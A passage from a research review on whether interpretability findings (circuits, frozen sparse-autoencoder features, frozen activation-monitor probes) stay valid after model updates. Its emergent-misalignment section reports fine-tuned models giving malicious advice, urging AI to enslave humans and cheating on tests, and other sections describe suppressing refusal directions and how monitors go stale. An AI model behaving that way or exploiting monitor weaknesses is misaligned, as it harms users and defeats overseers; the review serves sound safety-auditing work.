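Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers changed little. The changes shrank as accuracy levelled off. The pattern also held for two other adapter methods, full fine-tuning, and models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The largest model changed the most.

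Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components. If so, an audit's list of heads could remain fairly accurate after fine-tuning while its description of the connections between them became wrong. But heads look more stable than connections partly because of the method, which normally keeps a head in the circuit as long as any of its connections remains.

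Faithfulness scores stayed above 80% for most tasks, and the score for addition and subtraction was 77.5% before fine-tuning. The scores for entity tracking are similar but measure something different, because here the team extracted and scored a new circuit at each checkpoint. The search found a good circuit at every stage, but the scores do not measure how well the first circuit would have worked in the final model. Faithfulness here also compares the circuit's outputs with the model's, whether or not they are correct, so a circuit can score well by reproducing the model's mistakes.

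Noise in circuit discovery could produce some of the edge changes, but a further experiment suggests it does not produce all of them. The team retrained the model with larger adapters in the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums within 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the larger adapters were in five randomly chosen layers and the number of trained parameters was the same. If the edge changes had been pure noise, using them to choose layers should have worked no better than choosing at random.

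Circuits can also change on tasks that the model already does well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Instead of counting which edges entered or left a circuit, they added up how much the causal effect $I$ of every edge $e$ had changed:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \left| I_{\text{before}}(e) - I_{\text{after}}(e) \right|$$

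On a gendered-pronoun task, many of the important components changed even though accuracy was above 85% before training. Components changed less on average for tasks that the model had already mastered, but some change occurred even when initial accuracy was 100%.

Attention components changed much more than MLPs, so the team expects claims about skills such as copying a pattern to become outdated sooner than claims about stored facts. Sampling noise may account for part of this difference, because attention edge rankings also agreed less than MLP edge rankings when the team extracted two circuits from different random samples of the same data.

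### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Several studies suggest that the training method matters. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that model with Dr.GRPO. Dr.GRPO belongs to the GRPO (group relative policy optimization) family of reinforcement learning methods, which sample several answers to each question and reinforce those that score better than the others.

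The team searched each model separately for the attention heads involved in answering chemistry questions. The fine-tuned model's circuit contained 52% of the heads in the starting model's circuit, and the reinforcement-learning model's contained 68%. The reinforcement-learning model's outputs had moved further from the starting model's, yet it kept more of the circuit and more of its earlier abilities, so output similarity was a poor guide to circuit similarity.

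Much of the overlap between the circuits would be expected by chance because the circuits are large. The original circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 heads. A random set of heads the size of the fine-tuned model's circuit would include about 46% of those 297, and one the size of the reinforcement-learning model's circuit would include about 51%. Supervised fine-tuning preserved 6 percentage points more than chance, and reinforcement learning preserved 17 points more.

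| Model | Heads in its circuit | Share of original heads kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning after it | 296 | 68% | 51% |

Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so the experiment does not show how reinforcement learning alone would have changed the original model. The higher overlap could mean that reinforcement learning brought some of the old heads back into use, but it could also reflect variation between searches. The experiment also covers only one starting model.

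Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared models trained from the same starting point with different methods and found little difference between their circuits. They studied what a model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five with GRPO, three with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. In six of these, they disabled each of the 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most.

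In every version tested, seven or eight of the starting model's top eight heads reappeared. A control task that required recalling facts from memory shared none of them. Disabling the eight heads reversed the model's preference on 84% of the conflict prompts but on fewer than 1% of the recall prompts, so not every task needs these heads.

The team also extracted a direction from the starting model that separates cases where the model follows the prompt from cases where it relies on memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model lowered the share of answers that followed the prompt to 43%, compared with 70% after subtracting a random direction of the same size. Adding it to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's improvement without exceeding the team's limits on side effects. DPO therefore seems to rely on a mechanism already present in the starting model, though much of its effect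 remains unexplained.

Two GRPO versions kept all eight heads, but GRPO hardly changed how often the model followed the prompt, and a circuit is more likely to stay the same if the behaviour does. These results therefore do not show that GRPO preserves circuits better than the other methods. DPO is the stronger test because it changed the behaviour most, and it still kept seven of the eight heads. Gupta and Gupta caution that one stable direction and a stable set of heads cannot rule out new computation elsewhere.

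In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied the whole network instead of a small circuit. They compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after training. Two pairs used GRPO, one used PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement-learning method) and one used DPO. On mathematics problems that both models in a pair solved, they used gradients to estimate the strength of every connection.

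After GRPO or PPO, the average strength generally rose and was spread more widely over the network. In the PPO pair, it rose by 13% on the longest excerpts from one set of problems. DPO produced no consistent increase, and the average fell by 5% on another set of problems. The researchers think that GRPO and PPO engage more pathways because the model keeps learning from its own varied attempts, while DPO learns from a more fixed set of answers. But the study includes only one DPO pair, from a different model family and with different training data, so the method may not be the cause of the difference.

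These averages do not show whether the same connections matter before and after training, because they could rise if a model used its old circuit more strongly or if it switched to another of equal size. Wider activity is still a reason for auditors to search for components outside the old circuit after reinforcement learning.

### A pretrained circuit in a new setting

A circuit can also survive post-training but become active in new situations. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models respond to multiple-choice prompts that include a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They say a model caves when it follows the hint on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. They also tested three other kinds of misleading hint, including a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

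The same few attention heads accounted for most caving of all four kinds. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random heads. The circuit was already present before post-training, and base models often caved when they read the questions as plain text.

In chat format, most base models seldom answered correctly even without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a misleading hint to change. The team fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained misleading hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model then switched from correct to wrong answers after misleading hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads that the team had identified in Meta's chat version reversed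 54% to 73% of these errors.

This is an example of repurposing. An auditor who tested the base model only in chat format could have concluded that it had no serious problem with misleading hints, and a small, apparently unrelated update would have made that conclusion false.

Gupta and colleagues then examined the final reinforcement-learning stage in the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model families. They measured how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer. In 12 of 13 comparisons, this effect was larger in the reinforcement-learning checkpoint than in the DPO checkpoint it was trained from, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant.

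To locate the change, they swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints in six middle layers and left all the weights as they were. They scored each swap by how far it moved a model towards the other checkpoint:

$$M = \frac{\text{effect after swap} - \text{original effect}}{\text{other checkpoint's effect} - \text{original effect}}$$

Suppose a hint raises the wrong answer's probability by 20 points in the DPO checkpoint and by 30 points in the later one. If giving the DPO checkpoint the later one's attention patterns changes its increase from 20 to 27 points, the swap closes 7 points of the 10-point gap, so $M$ is 0.7. For hints that suggest an answer, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint received the other's attention patterns.

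Random sets of layers had much less effect when they excluded a later layer that contains one of the circuit's main heads. In Tulu, sets that included that layer worked about as well as the six middle layers, so the effect is less confined to those six than the main result suggests. The circuit played only a modest role in sycophancy when models wrote free-form answers. The team copied only some of the heads' weights between base and aligned models, so they conclude that post-training did not build this circuit but do not claim that it left the circuit unchanged.

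### Predicting the circuit before training

If a circuit found before fine-tuning reliably showed which components a model will use afterward, developers could train only those components. *Navigating by Old Maps* tests this idea on arithmetic. Training only the 800 components identified in the starting model worked better than training everything, but hardly better than training 800 random ones, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer components rather than from choosing the right ones. A circuit taken from a model that had already been fine-tuned gave much better results, but that circuit is available only after the training it was supposed to guide.

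Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the later circuit from the starting weights. They first run a very short round of fine-tuning on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This shows the direction in which training begins to move the weights. They then estimate how each component's importance score changes along that direction and extend the trend:

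$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \frac{K}{2}\,(s_0 + s_K)$$

Here $E$ is the component's estimated causal effect on the task, and $K$ is the number of short steps to project ahead. The rates $s_0$ and $s_K$ are the changes in $E$ per step at the start and at the projected endpoint. If a head's effect starts at 2, $K$ is 10, and the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per step, the predicted effect is $2 + 5 \times 0.4 = 4$. Nobody knows exactly how far real training will go, so the method averages the predictions for ten values of $K$.

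On Mistral-7B, the predicted components guided fine-tuning better than those chosen by existing methods. The advantage over analysing the briefly trained model grew as the task became harder. The researchers also applied the method to models with 13 and 30 billion parameters.

An auditor could use such predictions to decide which claims to retest first, but not to renew claims without retesting. To make the predictions, the auditor would need the developer's training data before the update. The method assumes that training continues fairly smoothly in its initial direction, so it could miss an abrupt reorganisation of the circuit. A prediction can also help fine-tuning without accurately describing the circuit that unrestricted training would produce.

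### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. The entity-tracking study provides enough data to calculate several measures for the same update, from Llama to Goat:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the old circuit in Goat | 73% ÷ 82% | 89% |
| Share of the old circuit found again | 54 ÷ 72 | 75% |
| Share of the new circuit that was in the old one | 54 ÷ 175 | 31% |
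| Jaccard overlap of the two circuits | 54 ÷ 193 | 28% |

A researcher could describe this update as preserving nearly nine-tenths of the mechanism, based on faithfulness, or as replacing almost three-quarters of it, based on overlap. Both figures are correct, but the low overlap mostly reflects the size of the second circuit, while faithfulness depends only on how well the old heads perform. Counting edges instead of heads would probably lower the overlap further. Gupta and Gupta list only the eight leading heads, which misses any change among the other 328.

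The model's starting ability probably also affects how much its circuits change. Circuits were more stable for entity tracking and for following the prompt, which the starting models could already do, than for arithmetic they had not yet learned. But these studies also used different measures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of starting ability. *Navigating by Old Maps* gives better evidence because it used one measure throughout and found smaller changes on tasks the model had mastered.

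The evidence about training method is weaker. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results in both the entity-tracking and arithmetic studies. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning. One study found that it does, but applied the two methods one after the other. Another started both methods from the same point and found almost no difference. A fair test would start both from the same checkpoint and train until the two models reached the same score on the new task.

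The amount of training matters, but the number of examples is a poor measure of it. About 200 examples were enough to activate the heads behind caving. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning preserved similar shares of the circuit when science scores were low, but different shares when scores were high. The size of the change in behaviour may therefore be a better warning sign than the length of the training run. But it is not sufficient, because the pronoun circuit changed on a task the model could already do.

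### What high faithfulness tells an auditor

If an old circuit has high faithfulness in an updated model, the auditor may infer that its components can still produce most of the behaviour on the tested prompts. Random circuits of the same size should do much worse, and this comparison matters most for large circuits. The three circuits that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found each contain about half of the model's heads, and all had faithfulness slightly above 1, even though the fine-tuned model's circuit contained only about half of the heads in the original circuit. Two quite different circuits can both be faithful, so the auditor has to score the old circuit rather than a new one found after the update.

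High faithfulness does not show that the model still depends on the circuit. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B into a later training stage on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. They scored how much the model's performance on the indirect-object task suffered when they disabled the circuit found at each checkpoint. The score was between 50% and 70% for almost all of the main pretraining stage but only 9% to 13% after the later stage, when the model could do most of the task without that circuit. If the same happened to refusal, blocking or monitoring the original components would miss other components that the model could use to refuse.

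The standard test also cannot detect most additions, because it disables every head outside the circuit, including any that the update has repurposed. If those heads contained a backdoor, the test would disable it, and faithfulness could remain high.

An auditor should therefore also disable the old circuit in the updated model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If little remains, the model still depends on the old components. If much remains, the next step is to search again with the same method and initial circuit size. Neither test shows that the old components still do the same job. Showing that requires the kind of patching Prakash and colleagues used to check each group's role.

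The results also depend on the prompts. The misleading hints had different effects in plain text and in chat format, so the auditor should use the format in which people will use the updated model. Most of the circuits in these studies perform short tasks with a single correct answer, in models with no more than 8 billion parameters. If a circuit for tracking boxes remains faithful after an update, that is little evidence that a mechanism behind a longer or more open-ended behaviour would survive the same update.

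## Frozen dictionaries: whether features keep their meaning

Many audits describe a model through the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of its attention heads. For example, an audit might claim that a certain feature is active on requests for weapons. Training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so after an update auditors often want to freeze the old SAE's dictionary of features and apply it to the new model. The dictionary may then reconstruct the new activations badly, or reconstruct them well but with features that have become active in different situations. The standard tests detect only poor reconstruction.

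### Two measures of reconstruction

A frozen SAE takes an activation $h$ from the updated model and produces a reconstruction $\hat h$. Unexplained variance compares the error with the normal spread of the activations around their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation every time. Values above 1 are possible.

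The other measure, the loss gap, tests whether the reconstruction preserves the information that later layers use to make predictions. Researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace $h$ with $\hat h$, and run the remaining layers. The loss gap is the resulting increase in the model's prediction error.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports both measures for two dictionaries trained on base models. One fine-tuned model had learned mathematics and the other Python:

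| Model | Similarity of activations before and after | Unexplained variance | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.32, then 0.42 | 0.15, then 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B (first version), Python | 0.67 | 0.03, then 11.27 | 0.51, then 4.21 |

In Mistral, the reconstructions became less accurate but the loss gap hardly changed, so the later layers made little use of what the SAE missed. In Gemma, the reconstructions were far worse than guessing the mean.

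Both measures are averages over many tokens. A feature active on one token in 100,000 barely affects either of them, so a dictionary could score well while misrepresenting the feature that matters most to an auditor.

### The first transfer tests

Tests in 2024 had already given reason to expect the Gemma failure. They applied base-model dictionaries to chat models and found good transfer for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but poor transfer for the first Gemma 2B. The explanation was that chat training usually changes the residual stream very little, but had made unusually large changes to Gemma's weights. The Python model was even further from the base model because its developer had started from Gemma's chat version.

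Even the successful dictionaries failed on tokens with extremely large activations. These were less than 1% of tokens, and many were at the very start of a text. The researchers left them out of most tests. They could repair the Mistral dictionary by training it on 5 million more tokens, instead of training a new one on 800 million, but they did not check whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret as those of a new dictionary.

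The study of the Python and mathematics models also measured how active each feature was on the same sample of text before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the correlation. This comes closer to testing meaning, because a feature's label summarises the texts on which it is active. The average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma. About 10% of Gemma's features still had a correlation above 0.8, so some labels may remain accurate even when the dictionary as a whole fails, though this small group could also be noise.

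### Feature drift in six models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically. They used two models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and trained SAEs on three layers of each base model. Every SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token.

They changed the text and the weights one at a time to measure the effect of each. Moving from web text to chat conversations raised the base model's unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model raised it by another 2% to 3%. Most of the degradation therefore came from the text, so an auditor who tests the old model on web text and the new one on conversations would attribute too much of it to the update. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The Qwen dictionaries hardly degraded, probably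 because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

The usual explanation for good transfer was that base and chat activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues checked this by running both models on identical text. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The team then calculated two ratios on these tokens only:

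$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\text{SAE's squared error on the chat activation}}{\text{squared distance between chat and base activations}}$$

The other, the intersection ratio, is the Jaccard overlap of the features active in the two models.

Suppose the squared distance between the two activations is 10 and the SAE's squared error on the chat activation is 4. The explained ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. Because this is below 1, the SAE describes the chat activation better than the base activation would. If each model activates 100 features on this token and they share 40 of them, the intersection ratio is 40/160, or 0.25.

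Across models and layers, the explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues concluded that chat training creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones become active, which they call feature drift.

The evidence for drift is good, but it does not rule out new features. An explained ratio of 0.7 means that the SAE's error is 70% as large as the difference between the models, and that error would include anything new that the dictionary cannot represent. The study also has no baseline for how much the active features would change if an activation moved equally far in a random direction. Because the team selected tokens on which the models disagreed, the low intersection ratios do not describe typical tokens.

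### Which features control refusal

The team then looked for the features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the SAE's features separately for the base model and the chat model, by how much more active each feature was on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The two lists of 64 features shared only 5.

To find out which list mattered, they combined the features on each list into a single direction, choosing weights to match the chat model's real refusal direction as closely as possible. They removed each direction from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones.

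| Features chosen from | Similarity to the real refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |

Before any removal, all the answers to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list suppressed refusal as effectively as removing the real direction, even though the two were only a rough match. Removing the direction built from the base model's list had little effect on refusal, even though its weights were fitted to the chat model's direction.

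An auditor who had studied only the base model could have listed the 64 features that best distinguish harmful requests in that model as the ones to watch. After chat training, the dictionary would have passed the reconstruction test, with degradation below 10%, but the list would have included only 5 of the 64 features that best distinguish harmful requests in the chat model. The old features may still detect such requests, which the study did not test, but a claim that refusal depends on them would be false. Good reconstruction shows only that an auditor can keep using the dictionary, not that the list of important features is still right.

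Prompt format may partly explain the mismatch. The chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received plain text, so the team measured activations at different final tokens. The case study also covers only one small model and one behaviour.

### Similar activations, different features

Fine-tuning a finished chat model usually changes it less than chat training changes a base model, but features can still shift. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and trained a separate copy on each of four tasks. Chopra then compared each copy with the original on the same text, using both the raw activations and the features of a frozen SAE. These are the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26:

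| Fine-tuning task | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

An auditor who looked only at the activations would have concluded that little had changed, even though at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 28% as long as either one. An SAE can also magnify a small change, because each feature switches on only when its signal exceeds a threshold. Chopra did not measure how much a random change of the same size would alter the features, so the low scores are a reason to recheck the feature labels but do not prove them wrong.

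Some of the affected features were unrelated to the task. At layer 22, features for computer code were the largest group among those that switched on or off most often after training on mathematics (5 of 20) and on the sentence task (4 of 10). These samples are small, but they suggest that auditors should also check features whose labels do not match the training data.

Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other training does, because safety training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method keeps ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the comparison is between three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

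Auditors may be able to predict some of the changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's mathematical ability, but zeroing random features did not. Before fine-tuning, the team put worked solutions from the training data into the model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. An auditor with access to the training data could use this method to decide which labels to recheck first.

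### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment shows why repurposed features matter for safety. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. So did fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing refusal training cannot be the whole explanation.

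To find the cause, the team used a frozen SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o:

1. They ran the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They took the top 1,000 and added each feature's direction $d$ to the original model's activations, $h' = h + \alpha d$, to see whether this caused misaligned answers. They limited the strength $\alpha$ so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
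3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and subtracted them from the misaligned models, to see whether the behaviour stopped.
4. They read the texts on which these ten features were most active.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation had increased enough in every misaligned model they examined to separate all of them from the aligned ones. Several of the other features represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

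The proposed mechanism is that the model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. When it is then fine-tuned to write insecure code, activating a villain persona makes that code more likely and so reduces the training loss. But the persona also makes the model behave badly on other subjects.

An audit of the original model could have correctly labelled this feature "morally dubious characters" and treated it as harmless knowledge about people and fiction. After fine-tuning, the label might still describe the texts that activate the feature, but the feature now also affects what the assistant says in its own voice.

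Finding the feature with the base model's SAE is strong evidence that it existed before the harmful fine-tuning. But using that SAE also biases the search towards old features, because a frozen dictionary has no entries for new ones. The study shows that an existing feature can produce the behaviour, but doesn't rule out that fine-tuning added something else.

### Persona features in open models

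In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a second copy on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies removes changes that come from the subject alone. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on good advice.

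From the 200 features that had increased most for each subject, the team picked those whose labels suggested a link to misbehaviour. Of these 126 features, 25 caused misalignment when added to an aligned model.

| Model | Label of the strongest feature | Misaligned answers from adding it | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
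| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

Pushing activations hard in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the team also tested 50 random features from the same top-200 lists in each of three models. These produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by label.

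Subtracting a single feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced the rate of misalignment to about 1%. However, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 raised the same problem, so an auditor has to test a persona feature both by adding it to the original model and by subtracting it from the fine-tuned one.

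*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes two explanations besides personas. One is that the model infers a harmful intent from the training data, and the other is that the training process itself favours general solutions over narrow ones. Researchers have used such different models and training set-ups that nobody can yet test these explanations against each other.

### Whether ordinary human text has the same effect

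Most datasets known to cause emergent misalignment were written by language models. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the texts that most activated the persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these texts produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same texts produced up to 10% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent.

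Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did get broad misalignment from human writing. They used chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, and both the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers had some effect, though the lowest-rated had a stronger one. Wang and colleagues also saw misaligned answers after training on human data, but mostly from models that had become incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in those models. Human-written training data can therefore cause problems, and a monitor on one persona feature may miss them.

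### How abruptly the behaviour appears

If misalignment appeared in one sudden internal change, developers could watch for that change and audit the model when it happened. Turner and colleagues reported such a transition in 2025 in models fine-tuned with a very small LoRA adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They saved the adapter every five steps and measured how sharply its path turned:

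$$\text{turn at step } t = \cos\!\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the adapter's weight vector at step $t$. The value is $-1$ if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and $+1$ if it reverses direction completely.

The path turned sharply at around step 200, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. When the team then trained the same model on safe advice and again on risky advice, the measure rose and fell many times without tracking the model's behaviour. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, with the rate of misaligned answers rising soon after training on risky advice began, but they could not reproduce the internal warning sign.

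They also found that an apparently abrupt recovery was partly an artefact of answer length. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched the lengths, further risky advice made the model misaligned again.

Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual pattern. In most of their runs, misalignment increased smoothly as the training loss fell. When the loss dropped very quickly, the behaviour would also appear to change suddenly.

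The scoring method, like other metrics with a threshold, can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In most of these studies, another language model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the misalignment rate.

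By late 2026, many teams had reproduced emergent misalignment, but the evidence for a dependable internal transition was weak.

### Using known features as an alarm

Persona features may give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than before on other tests.

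An auditor could therefore add suspicious features to the original model, record which ones cause harm, and measure their activation after every update. This takes much less effort than a new audit, but it works only while the dictionary still reconstructs the model well, and it covers only the harmful features the auditor already knows about.

Finding unknown features is harder. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor reading the labels might have noticed them. But Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activation changed and how much misalignment the feature caused, so the auditor would have to test each suspicious feature by adding and subtracting it.

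Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because the fine-tuning was short and the behaviour was obvious and already known to them. A frozen dictionary may be inadequate after longer training, for which they suggest tools such as crosscoders.

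## Frozen probes: whether activation monitors survive updates

A probe only has to separate two kinds of input, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to represent a model's activations in general. Probes therefore use little enough compute to run on every request. Developers call a probe that runs this way, with a threshold for raising an alarm, an activation monitor. After an update, developers would like to keep the old probe and threshold, because replacing them means collecting labelled examples and validating the monitor again.

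Studies from 2026 suggest that frozen probes usually survive quantization but often lose accuracy after fine-tuning. The information the probes need is usually still in the activations, so developers can often repair them. A probe's threshold can fail even when the probe still works well.

### How researchers score a probe

Most of these studies report AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

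AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update added 6 to all of them, the AUC would still be 0.89, but a monitor with a threshold of 6.5 would go from flagging none of the harmless requests to flagging all three.

### Two models, four monitors and twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The probes covered four tasks:

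- The harmfulness monitor detects harmful prompts.
- The privacy monitor detects text that contains personal information.
- The refusal monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" These prompts come from a public test set called XSTest.
- The high-stakes monitor separates serious situations from trivial ones, using synthetic prompts written from templates.

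Five of the updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusals, and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

Duan read the activations from six layers at the final token of each prompt and trained five versions of every probe on different subsets of the data. Three of the quantized models were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 combinations, or cells.

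Duan fixed three criteria before the full run. A cell was included only if the probe's AUC was at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 cells met this criterion. A drop in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as big, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update counted as an operational failure, meaning the probe was no longer usable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
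|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the form | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. Duan varied the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, and the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging the adapter also made almost no difference. Of the cells with a big drop in either the merged or unmerged form, 98% had one in both. The change in the weights therefore causes the drops, however the developer serves the adapter.

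Duan suggests that quantization has a mild effect because its designers try to preserve what the network computes, whereas fine-tuning can move the activations freely. This would also explain why QLoRA did the most damage even though 4-bit quantization alone did little.

For a developer who runs all four monitors, each at a randomly chosen layer, the LoRA rate implies

$$4 \times 0.433 \approx 1.7$$

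monitors with a big drop after one such update. This average holds even if the monitors tend to fail together.

The percentages are less precise than they would be if the 2,520 cells were independent. Cells that differ only in layer or training subset are closely related, and there are only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update. The merged adapters nearly duplicate the unmerged ones, so the fine-tuning results are based on four distinct adapters per model. The contrast with quantization is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the exact rates might not hold.

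### Which monitors go stale

The four monitors differed widely:

| Monitor | Median AUC before update | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
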